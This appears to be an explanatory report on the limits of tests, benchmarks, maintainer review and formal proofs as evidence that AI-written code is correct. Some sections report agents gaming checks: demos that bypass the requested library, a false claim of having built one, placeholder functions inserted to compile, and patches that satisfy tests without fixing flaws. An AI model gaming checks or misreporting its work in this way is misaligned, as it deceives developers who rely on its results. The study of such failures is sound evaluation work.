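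Good tests also make it worthwhile to generate more candidate programs. Iyengar used the public tests of CodeContests problems to select among programs written by three older models, then graded the selected programs with the full set of tests. The success rate rose from 2.9% with a budget of four small-model samples per problem to 15.3% with a budget of 256. Wrong programs rarely passed the public tests, so the success rate had not yet reached its limit.

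But stronger tests improve the final result only if the system can find a correct program to replace the ones they reject. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that checks patches for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, but adding it to the repair tool SPR produced only one more correct repair. Extra tests also take time that the system could spend on other candidates. Another study they discuss found that larger test suites reduced overfitting but sometimes produced fewer correct fixes within a fixed time limit.

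The kind of test matters too. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues review, researchers added generated tests whose expected answers came from the unrepaired program. The repair system then broke less of the existing behaviour in 16 of 19 relevant cases. But incomplete fixes improved in only two cases and got worse in two others, because the unrepaired program can't supply the right answer for behaviour that needs to change.

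Hidden tests add evidence that a program is correct only if their results aren't used to choose the program. If an agent learns that its program failed and retries until it passes, the hidden tests help select the program, even if the agent never sees them. A developer who wants an independent check therefore has to hold back some tests until the system has chosen its final program.

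## Defects that functional tests do not look for

Hidden tests provide independent evidence only about the behaviour they check. A patch can pass every test, including those the agent never saw, and still leave a security hole, break a feature that has no tests, or make the code harder to change.

Many of these defects produce a wrong result on some input, so a better test could catch them, but others produce no wrong results at all. Suppose a programmer pastes a shop's rule about free delivery over £50 into six different files. The shop charges every customer correctly, so no test of its charges can detect the duplication. It causes errors only if the shop later raises the limit to £60 and someone misses one of the six copies.

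### What maintainers reject

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often project maintainers would accept AI-written patches. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 were for METR's separate check on false rejections.

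The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. Because these decisions vary so much, METR used 68% as a baseline and divided each model's merge rate by it. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks, and the maintainers would merge its patches for 25%. Its adjusted merge rate is 25% divided by 0.68, or about 37%, which is 23 percentage points below its test score.

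Across the five models, the average gap was 35 percentage points before the adjustment and 24 points (standard error 2.7) after it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the variation in their decisions. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

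The maintainers could reject a patch even if it worked. They gave a main reason for each rejection, such as not fixing the issue, breaking other code, or poor code quality, which included wordiness and ignoring the project's conventions. The first two are functional failures that the benchmark's tests missed. Better functional tests could catch those, but not wordy code or ignored conventions.

The reasons maintainers rejected passing patches changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches from it that did not fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

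METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so small complaints about style probably don't explain the whole gap.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field when they came out, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

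METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, because it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. The maintainers also worked without the project's usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

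### Grading whether a patch is good enough to merge

Maintainers' reviews are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to turn maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' own maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

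FrontierCode uses hidden tests, but it also asks questions that hidden tests can't answer. Here is how its main checks would apply to a patch for the "divisible by 4" function:

| Question | How FrontierCode checks | A patch that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patch work? | It runs hidden tests | The function still treats 1900 as a leap year |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the bug? | It runs them on the original code, where they must fail | The only new test is for 2024, which the original code gets right |
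| Does the patch change only what it needs to? | It limits which files and how many lines can change | The patch also reformats every other file that handles dates |
| Is the code well written? | A language model reads the changes | The patch pastes the century rule into six files |

For some complex tasks, a language model also edits the hidden tests to match the names in the agent's code. This could have prevented the problem in the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, where every patch without a function called `get_annotation` fails the tests. But the model could also weaken a test by mistake.

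Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn a weighted share of the credit.

Lu and colleagues give an example in which the program behaves correctly and the patch still fails. The task is to create a C++ function called `LOG_WARNING`, which prints to the error stream, and to use it for every warning in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled long warnings in this way:

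```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n";
std::cerr << "Second line of the warning\n";
```

The second line goes directly to the error stream, `std::cerr`, so the user sees the whole warning. But if a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer who wrote the task made this a blocker.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version of the FrontierCode benchmark, released in October, which has 43% more blockers and requires larger changes. It also puts more weight on "thoroughness", which means meeting requirements that the prompt leaves out but an agent should be able to infer. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, a thorough agent fixes both.

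OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro treated many tests of unstated requirements as flaws. FrontierCode deliberately includes such requirements, on the grounds that real users rarely spell everything out. The two positions are compatible if a competent newcomer to the project could work out the unstated requirements. Nobody could infer the name `get_annotation` from the pylint issue, but a careful programmer might well search for other copies of a bug. Maintainers may overestimate what is obvious because they know their projects so well. As a safeguard, Cognition has each task's author write a correct solution that differs from the reference and check that it meets the criteria. The author also tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution.

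At the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 45.5%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports newer figures from Anthropic's own comparison on 9 November: 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic ran Fable at a higher effort setting than the one listed for Carbon, so their scores are not directly comparable. However, Fable scored lower at its maximum effort setting, where it cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the setting below.

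Fable's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero and no patch can score more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of the patches met every blocker. If the patches that met every blocker averaged 85%, they made up about 58% of the total.

Cognition reports that the first FrontierCode had an 81% lower false-acceptance rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily check this figure because Cognition made the measurement itself and keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Cognition also sells an agent that competes with products from some of the companies it ranks.

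### Missed requirements and damage to other code

An agent can also ignore a requirement stated clearly in the prompt if the tests don't check it. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) demonstrated this with two agents at Microsoft. The agents had to rebuild a web page table component, written in the React framework, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The instructions explicitly asked for separate, reusable parts, not one large demonstration.

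Because a library runs only when an application uses it, the 222 hidden tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to call the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run these tests while it worked and see which ones failed, but could not read their code. In the other six, it could not run them. Ma and colleagues also checked whether the demo used the library for four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

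| Agent | Could run the tests? | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 222 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 161–222 | 5 of 6 |

In seven runs, the demo had its own code for at least one feature, and the library's version was unused or missing. All seven scored 221 or 222. One agent put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library, then reported that it had built the component library. The run that scored 161 had a genuine library. It was the only run in which an agent had access to the tests but never ran them.

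To confirm the result, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's column-resizing code disabled. The same change to one of Claude's libraries made 12 of the 29 fail, because the demo depended on that code.

Agents without access to the tests built real libraries but missed between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours, while agents with access got nearly every behaviour right but often lost the structure that the user had asked for. Claude also dropped some good practices when it had the tests, even when its demo used the library. In all three runs without the tests, it wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own and the package file needed to publish the library, but it wrote neither in the six runs with them.

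This result comes from one task and two agents, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the problem is. Another benchmark, *AgentSWE* (2026), found a large gap between development scores and scores on held-out cases in a different kind of task. A coding agent receives a written requirement and a few examples and has to build a smaller agent for a recurring job. The held-out cases also test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. When the coding agent finished development with a score of 90 or more, the agents it delivered averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

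Damage to other code is easier to test for, because a project can rerun its old tests after every change. But those tests protect only the behaviour they check, and damage can accumulate. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests from the real histories of software projects. Agents that could complete most requests individually completed only about half the chains. They completed fewer than two in five chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test along the way.

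*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* attributes the loss on long chains of requests to mistakes that agents fail to notice and then build on, though some loss is inevitable because even a small chance of failure on each request adds up. Telling an agent once that its work was wrong recovered part of the loss, but a fresh start without that message did not.

### Code that works but is not secure

Security flaws are easy to miss because functional tests usually resemble ordinary use. This function looks up a customer's orders in a database:

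```python
def orders_for(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

| `name` | Right answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `Ada` | Ada's orders | The function returns Ada's orders |
| `O'Brien` | O'Brien's orders | The database reports an error |
| `x' OR 'a'='a` | No orders | The function returns every customer's orders |

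In the last row, the quotation mark after `x` ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since `'a'='a'` is always true, every order matches. This is called SQL injection, and the usual remedy is to send the name to the database separately from the command.

Random testing gives little protection here. A million ordinary names might never include the one in the last row, and the zero-failure bound would then put the failure rate below three in a million. But an attacker who knows about the flaw can choose that name and trigger it every time.

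*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov that measured function and security together. Kabanov tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from the existing benchmarks CyberSecEval and SusVibes. Each task was designed to expose a particular flaw. CyberSecEval uses short pieces of code, while SusVibes places the model in an open-source project that once had a real vulnerability.

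Between 83% and 95% of the models' answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw. An earlier generation of models produced working code 44% to 61% of the time. In one test, the model that wrote working code most often ranked last for security.

The models often knew what to do. In several cases Kabanov examined, a model described the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. A simple instruction to follow good security practice raised the combined score on the SusVibes tasks by only 1 to 8 points. More structured steps helped more:

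| Process | Answers that worked and avoided the flaw |
|---|---|
| Write the code | 24–36% |
| List likely attacks, then write the code | 43–49% |
| List likely attacks, write the code, then review its security | 47–56% |

The additional steps cost four to five times as much computation as writing the code alone, and about half of the tasks still failed.

These percentages don't apply to AI-written code in general, because the benchmarks use tasks selected because a known mistake was likely. They could also overstate security, since an answer that avoids the targeted flaw may contain a different one. Checkmarx paid for the study and benefits from its message, since it sells tools for finding security flaws in code. The company says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

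Some security flaws don't show up in a program's results. A login page that stores passwords insecurely still accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) discusses SecCodeBench-V2, a benchmark that checks security by running attacks against the code. Its creators acknowledge that code that passes these tests may still be vulnerable to attacks the benchmark doesn't include. For weak cryptography, passwords written into the code and information leaks, the benchmark uses a language model as the judge instead.

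Projects' own tests are unlikely to fill the gap. The same survey cites a study of 26,803 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in which 70.2% of the patches contained no test files. SWE-bench includes only tasks whose fixes also change the tests, so it would exclude those patches.

### Patches that stop a crash without restoring the right behaviour

Many benchmarks for fixing vulnerabilities check whether an input that crashed the program still crashes it after the patch. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, examined how much this check misses. They collected 112 real bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they ran the project's existing tests and the tests its developers had added with their own fix.

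For example, PHP's `range` function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed on some combinations of types because PHP treated a value as text when it wasn't. The developers corrected the condition that identified the types. Another possible patch adds a check just before the crash and reports an error unless both endpoints are text.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a call such as `range(9.9, '0')`, read the text `'0'` as a number and count down from 9.9. The developers' patch does this, while the other reports an error. Only the test the developers added distinguishes the two patches.

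Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on the full set of bugs:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the developers' new tests. The existing tests were of little use for judging the fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.0 failed to stop 25 of the crashes, but only three of its patches failed the existing tests, so at least 22 patches passed those tests without stopping the crash.

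Giving the agent more information about a crash mostly helped it stop that crash. For each of 62 bugs in Go projects, Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the source code of a small program that triggered the bug. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 69% to 95%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

Pogorelec (2026) points out in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that a patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying flaw. A patch can also remove the danger but fail the developers' tests. The alternative PHP patch, for example, prevents the dangerous memory access but rejects valid input. The developers' tests may also reject some acceptable patches, as SWE-bench's do. Failing these tests shows that a patch differs from what the developers wanted, but someone has to read the patch to see how serious the difference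 is.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password, sets a stricter standard. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the vulnerability and made no erroneous change to the application's behaviour. In research that began in May 2026, they tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. They varied the instructions and whether the agent could check its work and try again.

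Both models had a low success rate overall. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause of the vulnerability. Sometimes they fixed the vulnerability but subtly changed the application's behaviour. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to change behaviour, hide vulnerabilities or create new ones than to fix the known ones.

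That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. 1Password deliberately chose six vulnerabilities that needed complex patches, and these can't represent all security fixes. The two models also did most of the grading, each judging its own patches and the other's, although people reviewed their disagreements. As a security vendor, 1Password also has a commercial interest in the risks of automated patching. The kinds of failure are more convincing than the general claim, because Le and colleagues found similar ones with a different set of bugs, using tests instead of AI graders.

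### Which defects need a reader

A test can catch a defect if someone can name an input, or a change to the program's environment, that makes the program visibly go wrong.

| Defect | A test that could catch it |
|---|---|
| A patch breaks another feature | Use that feature after the patch |
| The same bug remains in similar code nearby | Run both parts on the input that causes the bug |
| A demo bypasses the library it should use | Disable the library and check that the demo stops working |
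| A customer's name can change a database command | Look up a name that contains a quotation mark |
| A security patch rejects valid input | Run the valid cases closest to the one that crashed |
| The source code contains a password | None that only checks results |
| The code is repetitive or hard to follow | None that only checks results |

A person or a tool has to read the code to find the defects in the last two rows. Reading also helps find the defects in the other rows, because someone has to suspect a defect before writing a test for it. PHP's developers knew that `range` should accept a mixture of numbers and text, so they could write a test that exposed the overcautious patch. A test writer who knew only about the crash would have had no reason to try that input.

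Readers make mistakes too. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already accepted, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found that agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. Tests give more consistent results, so a defect found by reading is worth turning into a test where possible. For the `LOG_WARNING` patch, a maintainer could temporarily make the function write to a file and check that the file contains the whole warning.

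## Other evidence that code is correct

A test written after someone finds a defect usually covers a single case. To cover more, programmers can state a rule that should hold for every input, then check the rule on many inputs or prove it. They can also compare new code with a program people already rely on, and watch how the new code behaves in use.

### Property-based testing and fuzzing

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule, called a property, and a generator that produces random inputs. A tool runs the program on those inputs and reports any that make it break the rule. The programmer doesn't have to work out the expected answer for each input.

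A sorting function, for example, should return its elements in order, and they should be the same elements it received:

```python
from collections import Counter

def check_sort(sort, xs):
    ys = sort(list(xs))
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))    # in order
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)                 # same elements
```

`Counter` records how many times each element occurs. Here are three wrong sorting functions:

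| Function returns | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| `[]` | Always passes | Fails unless the input is empty |
| `sorted(set(xs))` | Always passes | Fails if the input repeats a value |
| `xs` | Fails unless the input is already in order | Always passes |

If the programmer forgets the second check, the first two functions pass on every possible list, so testing more lists doesn't help. With both checks, each list of whole numbers has only one acceptable answer.

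Whether random tests find a bug also depends on how the generator chooses inputs. As a sorting function, `sorted(set(xs))` fails only on lists with repeated values. If the generator fills each list with five random 32-bit integers, the chance that any of a million lists contains a repeat is about 0.2%. If it uses the digits 0 to 9, about 70% of the lists contain one. The zero-failure bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the generator's.

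Many programs have no property as complete as this one. Compression programs are commonly tested by checking that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that never compresses anything also passes. Fuzzers usually check even less, often only whether the program crashes.

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a language-model agent that infers properties of existing code and tests them. The agent found bugs in the widely used packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. The researchers checked the results extensively by hand before reporting bugs to the developers, which matters because an inferred property can be wrong.

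Developers also fuzz AI-written code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. After the translation passed Bun's tests, the team began fuzzing all of its parsers, the parts that read code and data files. The fuzzer ran them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Some of the bugs behind these fixes may have come from the original Zig code.

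A related method replaces the fixed input of an ordinary test with a range of possible inputs. A verification tool then analyses all of them within set limits, instead of running a random selection. *HarnessLLM* (2026) used a language model to convert tests from nine Rust libraries in this way. The 294 resulting tests exposed six real memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't.

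### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. This example uses Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs:

```lean
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_ok (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers. The specification comes after `theorem` and requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs (`∧` means "and"). The last two lines tell Lean how to build the proof. They split it into two cases:

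- If *a* ≤ *b*, the program returns *b*, which is at least as large as both.
- Otherwise *b* < *a*, and the program returns *a*, which is again at least as large as both.

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of the proof. The proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers without running the code being verified on any of them.

A proof checker's kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

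But this specification is too weak. A program that returns *a* + *b* also meets it, because the sum of two non-negative whole numbers is at least as large as each of them. The specification must also require the result to equal *a* or *b*. Omitting this requirement lets a wrong program through, just as omitting the second check on the sorting function did, except that this wrong program comes with a valid proof.

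A proof also depends on whatever its author assumes. Lean's `axiom` command makes the kernel accept a statement without proof. The Ethereum Foundation examined the assumptions behind a published proof for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The proof depends on Lean's kernel, its authors' translation of the official processor specification, and certain lookup tables all being correct, and on the system's memory behaving consistently.

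### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification used to take years of expert work, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

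The libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Each test is a small program that passes an input to the library and checks that nothing goes wrong. The project turned the tests' expected outcomes into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the compiled test programs met these specifications for every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

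OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. The kernel of Rocq, another proof system, checks them, so nobody has to read them all. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. When Claude had to change a library first, the proof applies only to the changed version.

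The guarantee has several limits:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| 239 fuzz-test entry points | Other ways of using the libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong outputs that no assertion checks |
| Programs with a single thread and all their code in one file | Programs that run several threads or load libraries as they run |
| A mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor | Faults in real hardware |

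An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could still have a valid proof, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the picture. The proofs rule out a serious class of security flaws, but they don't show that the libraries work correctly.

Proving properties of the compiled program avoids relying on the compiler, which can introduce errors when it translates correct source code. But most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which run different instructions from RISC-V processors and, according to Leip (2026), are harder to model. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete run of a compiled x86 Linux program.

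Other projects prove properties of the source code. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove 22 theorems about parts of liblzma, a data-compression library written in C. The theorems cover memory safety and a limited form of correctness, which means that if a function's inputs meet stated conditions and the function finishes, its result matches the researchers' model. The agents built the proofs and the proof assistant Rocq checked them, but people controlled the specifications. The work also exposed a case of undefined behaviour, where the rules of C don't determine what the program does.

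### When the specification is wrong

Proofs move much of the difficulty from checking the program to writing the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) shows how often specifications are wrong through an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. For each problem, a model writes a formal specification from the description and proves that it is equivalent to a human-written reference specification. The model must also write a program and prove that it meets the reference.

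Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications wrong, and its creators accepted every finding. An earlier check that tested the specifications on generated inputs had flagged only 18 entries. The descriptions of another 13 problems allowed more than one reasonable specification.

A weak reference can cause both kinds of grading error. Suppose the reference for `larger` requires only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. A program that returns *a* + *b* would pass, but a model that wrote the full specification would fail because it couldn't prove it equivalent to the weaker one. CLEVER's method can also accept a useless specification. If two specifications are both impossible to meet, they are logically equivalent, so the model can prove that they match.

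The audit also shows how quickly models have improved. Sosso and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems solved under CLEVER's own rules | Up to 59 of 161 |
| Specifications that reasonably matched the description | 87.0–98.8% |
| Programs proved to meet a sound reference specification | 67.9–92.3% |
| Success on the whole task when the benchmark's materials were sound | 75.2–96.2% |

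In CLEVER's original evaluation, which used a different time limit, no system solved more than one problem under the benchmark's rules. The result in the second row is less certain than the others because the agents judged whether the specifications were valid, and the researchers closely inspected those judgments only for the Claude agent.

Most other benchmarks of verified code supply the specification, so they test only whether a model can write the program and the proof. They don't test whether it can write the specification, a step in which CLEVER's own creators made many mistakes.

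Asking for several specifications doesn't reliably solve the problem. Sosso and colleagues had Claude write up to four for each of 105 problems where its specification had not been accepted. Only 15 of the 290 candidates matched the reference, and they covered 11 problems. Unclear user requests present the same difficulty, because a proof can't show which reading the user intended.

A proof may also concern a simplified model of a program rather than the program itself. A Lean proof that *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is the sum of the first *n* whole numbers would apply to numbers of any size, but it wouldn't cover the Java version, which gives a negative answer for 46,341. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model formalise an existing code base, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells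 verification services, consider the bugs real but point out that the exercise did not prove the code correct.

Testing can help check a specification or a model. OpenNET describes an interpreter for part of Python that Claude wrote in Rust, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard version of Python, behaves. The proof covers every program within that account. The researchers also ran the new interpreter and CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. This agreement is evidence that the formal account is accurate.

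### An existing test suite as the standard

When programmers translate a program into another language, they can check the new version against the old one, since both should behave the same way. Bun was a good candidate for this because its tests were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun itself used. Programmers could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions without changing them.

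In May 2026 Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust over 11 days. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust code and two others looked for differences from the original. Once the program could run, for each failing test file, one copy proposed a fix and two others reviewed it.

At one stage, Claude made code compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and the whole suite passed on Linux a day and a half later. Before merging the new version, Sumner checked that the tests were really running. On Debian Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions, and nobody had skipped or deleted tests to make it pass.

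The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. Sumner gives details of four:

| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rust removed a necessary step from the release version | Live updating broke in some React projects |
| A conversion function required an even number of bytes | Bun stopped when reading some malformed text |
| A temporary setting of 64 replaced the original 2,048 | Bun stopped on projects with more than about 270,000 stored file names |
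| Bun processed colour codes after inserting package names | An extra "r" appeared after some names |

The first fault came from a line that worked roughly like this:

```rust
debug_assert!(insert_file(file) == expected);
```

In a debug version, which developers use while working on a program, the line inserts the file and checks the result. In a release version, Rust removes the whole line, so the program never inserts the file. The equivalent line in Zig had inserted the file in both versions. A test that ran only on the debug version would pass no matter how many inputs it tried.

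Claude had used the suite to decide what to fix, so a clean run is weaker evidence that the code is correct. But the translation also followed the old code closely, so the tests weren't the only constraint. The suite already had gaps before the rewrite. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, which had used the same suite.

The port shows how much a large test suite can help AI-written code when an existing program already defines the required behaviour. It is less informative about new features, which have no old program to copy. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. The count of 19 includes only regressions found by July 2026.

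### Staged release and monitoring

Sumner merged the Rust version before being ready to release it to everyone. Users could first opt in to a "canary", an early release that lets developers find problems before the main one. Claude Code began using the Rust version in June 2026. Willison (2026) confirmed this by running a short script inside Claude Code that showed a Bun version still available only as a canary. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed any other difference.

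In a typical staged release, developers give the new version to a small share of users and compare its errors, speed and other measurements with the old version's. If nothing looks wrong, they increase the share. Otherwise they switch users back.

Releasing a new version to a small share of sessions first gives evidence that a test suite can't provide, because the inputs come from real use. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, and a new fault crashes one session in 10,000. If 1% of sessions, or 10,000 a day, use the new version, the chance of seeing at least one crash is about 63% after one day and 95% after three. Releasing the new version to everyone at once would crash about 100 sessions on the first day.

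Monitoring works best for failures that leave an obvious trace, such as a crash. The "divisible by 4" function returns a normal-looking answer for 1900, so someone would have to notice that it was wrong. A version released in March may also run perfectly for eleven months and then mishandle 29 February, and early users may differ from later ones. Switching back doesn't recover stolen data or repair records the program has already damaged.

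A warning is useful only if it leads to action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from an effective gate, which stops the change. It also recommends widening an agent's authority gradually within one kind of action, and not treating success there as evidence about other kinds. For example, an agent that has updated documentation reliably for months has not shown that it can safely change a payments database.

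### Reporting the evidence

A label such as "tested" or "verified" can't convey these differences. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. It could refer to a proof that a program never crashes or a proof that all its answers are right.

Benchmark scores have a similar problem. Ganhotra argues that public leaderboards should include audit records and that companies should publish the same information for their internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, but gave no details of the tasks or how they were checked. Outsiders can't tell whether the benchmark's tests reject correct code or accept wrong code.

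For individual patches, Wu and colleagues propose an evidence profile with five parts:

- **Test provenance and exposure:** who wrote the tests, and which tests or results were visible while the patch was being written.
- **Behavioural scope:** which inputs, features and properties the checks covered.
- **Oracle basis and dependence:** where the expected answers came from, and whether they share a source with the patch.
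- **Execution integrity:** which software versions and tests ran, and what failed, timed out or did not run.
- **Label adjudication:** how people decided whether the patch was correct, including any disagreements or unresolved cases.

The profile describes the evidence without scoring it, and strong evidence in one part doesn't make up for a weakness in another. Wu and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of independence, since a test hidden from an agent can still be based on the same misreading of the task, or the model may have seen the test during training. They have not yet measured whether different people would fill in the profile the same way, or whether using it would save reviewers time.

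Suppose a family-history website accepts 29 February 1900 as a date of birth. An agent corrects the leap-year function and adds three tests, which pass. Of the project's 412 existing tests, 409 pass and three don't run. A developer then compares the function with Python's own leap-year function for every year from 1 to 9999 and finds no differences.

| Part of the profile | What the developer records | What follows |
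|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | The agent wrote three tests and saw the results of the existing ones. The developer made the comparison afterwards. | Only the comparison played no part in producing the patch |
| Behavioural scope | The checks cover the function and the date-entry form, but not imported family trees | Imported trees may still contain the wrong date |
| Oracle basis and dependence | The agent's tests and Python's function both apply the Gregorian rule to every year | Their agreement doesn't show that this is the right rule for early dates |
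| Execution integrity | Three existing tests did not run because they need a database | The patch may affect saved records |
| Label adjudication | The developer accepts the patch for dates from 1900 onwards and marks dates before 1582 as unresolved | Someone has to decide whether the site should use the Julian calendar for them |

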